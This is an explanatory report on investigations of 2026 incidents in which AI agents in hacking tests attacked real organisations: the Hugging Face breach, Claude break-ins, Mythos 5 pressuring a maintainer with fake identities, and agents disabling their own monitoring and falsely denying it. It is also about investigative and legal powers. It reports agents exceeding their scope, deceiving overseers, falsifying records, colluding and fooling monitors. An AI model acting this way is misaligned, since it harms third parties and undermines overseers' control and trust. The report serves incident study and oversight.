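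Investigators usually guard against a bad record by checking it against a second one that the same fault could not have affected. In the Tempe crash, for example, Volvo's control modules confirmed the speeds in Uber's data. The message board could serve as a second record of what agents had told one another, but it was not fully secure either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted it. The researchers doubted that anyone had altered it, because agents had little reason to and every deletion attempt the researchers examined had failed. Hugging Face's own logs were a safer check, but they covered only what happened on its servers.

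### AI agents as analysts

The transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 typical novels, according to Semafor. That is nearly eight novels each. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes for each transcript. So they gave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol, and spot-checked the results.

The analysis agents went through all the transcripts 12 times, each time looking for a particular kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to help other agents. They rated each passage they found from one to five for importance. Further agents then read the highest-rated passages and wrote reports. The reports ran to more than 1,000 pages and, according to Wijk and colleagues, often failed to highlight the most important findings.

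The agents' output also contained errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified actions. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood scientist, afterwards half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

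GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, on the grounds that other agents on the board had approved the change.

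A more basic conflict of interest was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for at least some of the checking would have been safer, since unrelated models are less likely to share a bias.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When an analysis agent reports that a particular agent wrote a particular sentence, a person can look it up. A claim that something hardly ever happened is much harder to check. For instance, the researchers reported that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did so. They based this on a search that returned ten possible cases, some of them false alarms. People could read those ten, but they could not read everything the search had passed over.

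### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack before the outside researchers began. Its technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with records from its own servers. It used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run itself, to help analyse the attack. The commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

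The two reconstructions match well on timing. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives daily totals that put 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent, on 11 July. Activity on the message board peaked the same day. The counts come from different companies' systems, so the match is good corroboration.

Hugging Face wrote of a single agent and inferred that it wanted to "steal the test solutions", but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to find out how the scorer worked. They had analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30. The researchers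 did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The order of events better supports their conclusion. The agents had been able to produce the flag for any task since shortly after the board began, so most of them had little need for stolen answers by 11 July. Hugging Face could not have known this from its logs. It found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. An agent might have wanted those files for the answers or for clues about the scoring. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them, whereas removing the impossible tasks might have stopped many from looking for a way to cheat.

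An agent's reasoning can also help explain a pattern in the logs. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noticed that the attacker only ever asked the company's cloud provider to simulate destructive commands. In one of OpenAI's transcripts, an agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", though it went on using stolen credentials. One agent's reasoning cannot account for all the simulated commands, but it suggests an explanation that nobody could have got from the logs.

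OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the outsiders. It is shorter than theirs, at 37 pages to 91 according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covers a longer period. It traces the first message boards to training runs in May and continues to 19 July, when agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems. It is also the better source on the damage and on the warnings that OpenAI missed.

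On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios also reported. On 5 July, another alert led OpenAI to shut down the affected server, but the managers responsible for incidents did not grasp the board's significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and a new board was running the next day. The outside researchers could not assess these decisions because their remit did not cover OpenAI's response.

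OpenAI's report says much less about why the agents acted as they did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work and both relied on OpenAI's records. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

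### What the agreement left out

The researchers could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs.

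The data also covered a short period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of it came from 7 July or later. The researchers saw only one transcript from before 7 July, and none from the breach of OpenAI's own systems that followed.

They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore use resampling to test why agents joined the attack, so the conclusions about motive rest on what the agents wrote and the order in which they acted.

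Because of these exclusions, outsiders could not investigate the most likely root cause. OpenAI reported that it had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and that some of this training took place while agents had internet access and an unintended message board. One employee told the researchers that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed requests from the board. This explanation is plausible, but no outsider has tested it, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training and use from the published report.

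OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The researchers' private report contained more than 100, and they paraphrased many of the others. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers have to take their word for this, but the statement is still some evidence, because the researchers could have left it out.

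Critics objected that three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size, and that OpenAI had excluded the most alarming part, the takeover of its own systems, from the investigation. Some argued that the report should not count as independent because the company chose the questions, edited the text and would decide whether to invite outsiders next time.

The objection to the scope is convincing, since a safety board would have wanted to examine the June warnings and the later breach. The claim that OpenAI controlled the findings is harder to support. OpenAI gave the researchers better data after they pointed out the gaps, and they published details that reflect badly on it, including that agents had falsified its records. But if OpenAI had refused to let them return, their published account would have missed the falsified transcripts and most of the joint projects.

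METR has no legal power to enter an AI company, and Cotra told Patel that no industry standard or authority requires developers to track and report such incidents. METR's work therefore depends on good relations with developers. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but did not say which decisions the concern had affected.

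## What did developers and the UK institute learn from their own incidents?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic found four in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. That same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents it was testing had targeted real people. Anthropic and the institute could both rerun the model behind their most serious case, unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI. Anthropic's reruns overturned its first explanation within six weeks. Neither organisation established why training had produced the behaviour.

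### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had identified three incidents by the next day and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the break-ins.

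An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its AI-run search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

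| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised the company |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user data from a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
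| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system after trying to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's judgement, nothing else as serious.

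Testing a search on known incidents is sensible, but four is a small number. A search that misses one serious incident in five would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Having Claude review Claude is also risky. When Anthropic tested one of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

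### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

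Anthropic had based these conclusions mainly on what the models wrote in their chains of thought. On 9 September it published a different diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

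Much of the new evidence concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic took each output that the model's tools had returned during the incident and showed it on its own, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. It had described 72 per cent of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27 per cent were real.

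That comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, and they did not have the instruction that there was no internet access. A human contestant who trusted the organisers might also have taken a realistic website for part of the game.

But trust in a false instruction does not explain why Mythos 5 became less willing to admit that its actions might affect real systems, because the instruction stayed the same throughout the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Mythos 5 acknowledged it in about 88 per cent of answers soon after committing to its plan, about 15 per cent by action 250, and near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. By then it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

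Resampling gave more direct evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the environment was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

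A model can, however, write that a target might be real and still think it probably isn't. Anthropic therefore tried a notice stating explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After reading it, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its view of whether the target was real therefore did affect its behaviour, but it abandoned the original route only when the evidence was overwhelming.

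The timing of a warning mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue.

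Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's internal processing conflicted with its written reasoning. The company's interpretability tools found a signal for "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations, and the case against the July explanation does not depend on it.

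### Different models, different remedies

The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always ended the task within four turns of losing its assigned target, so the same instruction might have prevented this incident.

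Opus 4.7 had treated its target as a real company throughout, so further evidence that it was real made almost no difference. It acted against the company in 69 per cent of reruns with an unedited transcript and 67 per cent with a record showing that the business was long established. A banner on the company's system denying access reduced this to 23 per cent, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

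In the July account, all three models had roughly the same excuse, a false belief about the test. The reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 mainly needed to check whether it had permission, while Mythos 5 needed to take possible harm seriously before it was certain.

### What Anthropic found in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. Milder forms did occur in training, such as reasoning in which Mythos 5 treated breaking an instruction as acceptable because the automated tests wouldn't check. An AI classifier flagged such reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes early in one stage of training and 2.0 per cent late in it. The rate should have risen if that stage had rewarded such reasoning.

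A narrower search found episodes in which Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These made up about 0.025 per cent of the total. In training, the model was right that the environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks that so much training in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

Anthropic also believes that leaving out one type of training exercise probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. In these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned its reward by accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with them and one without. It suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that version, which it now considers a mistake.

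A later experiment partly supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. But the company had expanded the exercises since making its original choice, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the exercises it originally left out would have made.

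In a safety board's terms, the decision is a plausible contributing factor. Outsiders would have struggled to find it, because it came from an internal comparison of two models, one of which the public never saw.

### The UK institute's case

The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and within about an hour they stopped the tests and isolated the machines. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took at most three days.

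The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

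The rate of 21 per cent (nine of 43 runs) is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs were not independent. Agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It listed this among the causes and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This error can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed.

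The institute was more cautious about what the agent had believed than Anthropic had been five days earlier. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. It also began checking for earlier cases, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Replaying the UK incident

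The institute's researchers published their own reruns on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When an agent's history grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from such a summary, at a point just before it had submitted the malicious code, and changed the summary's contents. A simulator supplied all the responses, so the agent could not reach anyone real.

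They first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns.

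An explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", worked much better than a set of facts from which the model should have worked one out. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 reruns, and with so few reruns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line always stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its notice in the latest tool output and followed the model for five turns, while the institute put its information in a summary of past work and let the run continue for up to 50 turns. If momentum matters as much as Anthropic suspects, the institute's version would have been easier for the model to disregard.

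Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of argument in its answers that did not support its conclusion. In 90 per cent of answers, for instance, the model cited a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack could therefore continue.

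The researchers called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion the model needed had influenced how it read the evidence. The term describes the pattern well but is less secure as a causal explanation, because the model may already have chosen to attack and produced the arguments afterwards. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the institute cautioned that its evidence could not settle this.

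Anthropic studied the same runs and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. When it reran the attack from the middle and later stages, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2 per cent of cases, according to Tech Times UK. In a separate test, it stopped in 5 per cent of cases when researchers added evidence that the developers were real people. These results agree with the institute's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations. The two teams had worked closely and discussed their findings along the way, and the institute used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run its simulations and classify the results.

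### Have newer models improved?

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. Three of those four were Anthropic models released after Mythos 5.

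The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful with real targets, since it correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the change. The institute says it cannot tell. Anthropic had suggested in September that changes in training were responsible, with some evidence from its experiment with the additional exercises.

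Anthropic's own simulation produced much worse figures for the newer models than the institute's test. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. In the institute's test, Opus 5 had delivered malicious code in 1 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and its simulator actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst of the three models in both tests, but neither test gives a dependable estimate of how often any of them would attack a real person.

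### OpenAI's unexplained cases

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that "benign" over-persistence might be the cause, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

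Reruns could test whether over-persistence explains the agent's behaviour. If the agent was only trying to finish its work, it should leave the monitoring alone when it isn't in the way. The false denial also needs explaining, although a model can give a wrong account of its actions without having planned to deceive anyone. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, "unexplained" is a more useful finding than the confident one Anthropic published in July, because it doesn't lead engineers to the wrong fix.

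### How far to trust a self-investigation

These investigations were fast by the standards of transport safety boards:

| Case | Harmful acts | Detection | First public account | Fuller diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 9 September |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | Preliminary only |
| UK institute's incident | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 23 October |

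Anthropic took 47 days from detection to its fuller diagnosis, and the institute took 87. The transport investigations described earlier took a median of about 20 months, though they ended with a formal finding of probable cause. Detection went much less well. Anthropic had the transcripts of its April incident all along but looked for such cases only after a competitor's disclosure.

Anthropic also had better access than any outsider has had to a developer's incident. It could restart an unreleased model, search its training records and retrain a model to test an idea. The institute had the transcripts and could run the models with their full reasoning visible, but it lacked information about their training. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore said they had relatively indirect evidence that training had favoured finishing tasks.

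The drawback is that an organisation investigating itself decides which records to search, what counts as serious and which cases to study closely. Anthropic examined three of its incidents in depth and gave the fourth only a preliminary assessment. By September it had released the transcript of only one of the seven runs, saying it withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, so outsiders could check only part of its analysis.

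The July explanation also suited Anthropic, since a badly configured test is less damaging to an AI company than a badly behaved model. Anthropic attributed the error to haste, which is believable because it withdrew the explanation within six weeks and disclosed an embarrassing decision about training. The institute had the opposite incentive, to blame the model, because it had chosen to give the agents internet access. Its October study dealt only with the model's failings, but the institute had already acknowledged its own failings in August.

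An outside review could test both accounts. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if they began on the day of the announcement. The two sides could extend it, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed. OpenAI's outside investigators had six days on site.

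In October, the institute was also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. Anthropic's September diagnosis and the institute's October study therefore each came before any findings from the corresponding METR review. However, preparing for METR had already improved Anthropic's own investigation, because the company came across the transcripts containing the January incident while doing so.

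## Who may investigate an AI failure, and with what powers?

METR could review incidents at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, only because the companies agreed. Public bodies are gaining legal powers over AI developers, but many of the new laws only entitle an authority to be told about incidents. The European Commission can also demand documents and test models. In early December 2026 it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, though lawyers dispute whether the law covers what happened.

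### Five separate powers

An investigator needs five powers, and a law can grant any of them without the others. The first is the right to be notified, which requires a company to report a failure, usually by a deadline. The second is the power to preserve evidence, so that the company cannot delete logs or replace the model too soon. The third is the power to compel records and testimony that the company would rather not provide. The fourth is the power to test the model by running it, ideally in the version that failed. The fifth is the power to publish findings, even ones the company dislikes.

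If a regulator had only the right to be notified, the retailer could report that an agent had deleted a database by mistake, and the matter might end there. The regulator would need the transcript to check that account, and the original model to find out whether the database's name had misled the agent.

| Body | Receives notice | Can preserve evidence | Can compel records and testimony | Can test the system | Can publish |
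|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, for transport accidents | Yes, in aviation | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Yes, of serious incidents | Through a voluntary code | Documents and information | Yes | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No | No | No | Anonymised yearly summary |
| Australia's planned AI regulator | Planned | Not announced | Not announced | Planned, through the AI Safety Institute | Not announced |
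| METR staff inside Anthropic | Through their access | No legal power | No legal power | By agreement | Yes, after narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | No legal power | No legal power | Within an agreed scope | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

The European Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists separate articles of the Act for requesting documents, evaluating models and requesting corrective measures. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission may request source code as well as ordinary access to the model. The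 request must state its purpose and a deadline, and a company that refuses faces fines, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*.

In principle, this would allow the kind of reruns Anthropic did on its own models. But a right of access helps little if the company no longer has a working copy of the model, and OpenAI has deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

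### Deadlines for reporting

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
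| EU general-purpose AI code | Companies that signed it | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Signed December 2025, to take effect January 2027 |
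| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of advanced AI | 7 days | Bill in the US Congress |

High-risk systems under the EU Act include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the amended text of the rule for reporting serious incidents involving these systems. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and a serious incident. The table shows the maximum time allowed, counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, learns of the incident. The first report may be incomplete.

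The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If such a rule had covered the retailer's agent, its provider would have had to tell the authorities before replacing the model over the weekend. However, the article doesn't say that the provider must wait for permission, so an authority that responds slowly could still lose the evidence.

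General-purpose models fall under separate rules. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly excludes incidents involving models with systemic risk, which providers report to the AI Office. The Act doesn't say how many days providers have to report these incidents, so the voluntary code sets the deadlines.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that amendments in force by late July had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body. The reporting duty may therefore have little practical effect before then.

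A short deadline also does little if the law covers few incidents. As enacted, SB 53 covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that define it) only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases such a risk. An agent that broke into a company's servers and copied data without hurting anyone might not be covered.

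### How long companies must keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must companies that use the systems (appliedAI Institute, *Record keeping*). Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

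Six months is much better than the 30 days for which Anthropic kept inputs and outputs by default in 2025. It would still have been too short for the Claude incident of January 2026, which Anthropic found about seven months later. Companies that signed the general-purpose code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but that helps only once somebody has found the incident. By then, the company may already have deleted the raw transcripts.

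An authority that receives an incident report also depends on which facts the company chooses to include. If Anthropic had reported its first three incidents to a regulator on 30 July, the report would probably have attributed them to a badly configured test, as its public account did that day. The regulator would have received the report on time but been misled about the cause. It would have needed to rerun the models, or require Anthropic to do so, to discover the error.

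### Three months to learn of a break-in

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

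| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 10 to about 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, five days after the email arrived.

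The agency therefore spent 83 days unaware that an outsider could run commands on its server without a password. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A similar delay could have done much more harm if the agent had found a way into the systems of a hospital or power station.

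A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If the clock had started on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by 14 days, a seven-day limit by 22, and a 72-hour limit by 26. Even with the 72-hour limit, the agency would have waited 57 days after the breach. Most of that time passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, so a duty to monitor agents' actions would have helped more than a shorter deadline. The government's own nine-day delay also suggests that companies need a known contact who can pass on an urgent report.

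Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, the review that followed was to assess whether Australia's laws, reporting arrangements and government systems were ready for such an incident. Its scope did not include why a model with a research task had started hacking.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. None yet creates a duty or sets a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, including a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models.

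Two other recommendations could conflict. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one would protect developers that disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia's existing "limited use" rules restrict what government agencies may do with information that companies share about cyberattacks. The other would make it a crime for a company to take no reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes.

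The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. But a company that fears prosecution has less reason to search billions of old runs. Parliament could reduce this conflict by protecting what a company reports promptly and reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment.

### Can the Commission investigate a research test?

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a report by the broadcaster Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

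*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations into the two companies in December or delay them until January. As of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing both companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any EU-based organisations. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

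The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and the legal dispute is about where this exemption ends. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The main argument for an exemption is that both companies' agents were taking part in tests when they attacked outsiders.

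People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol because it was already public when it took part in the Hugging Face attack. The exemption is more likely to cover the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents.

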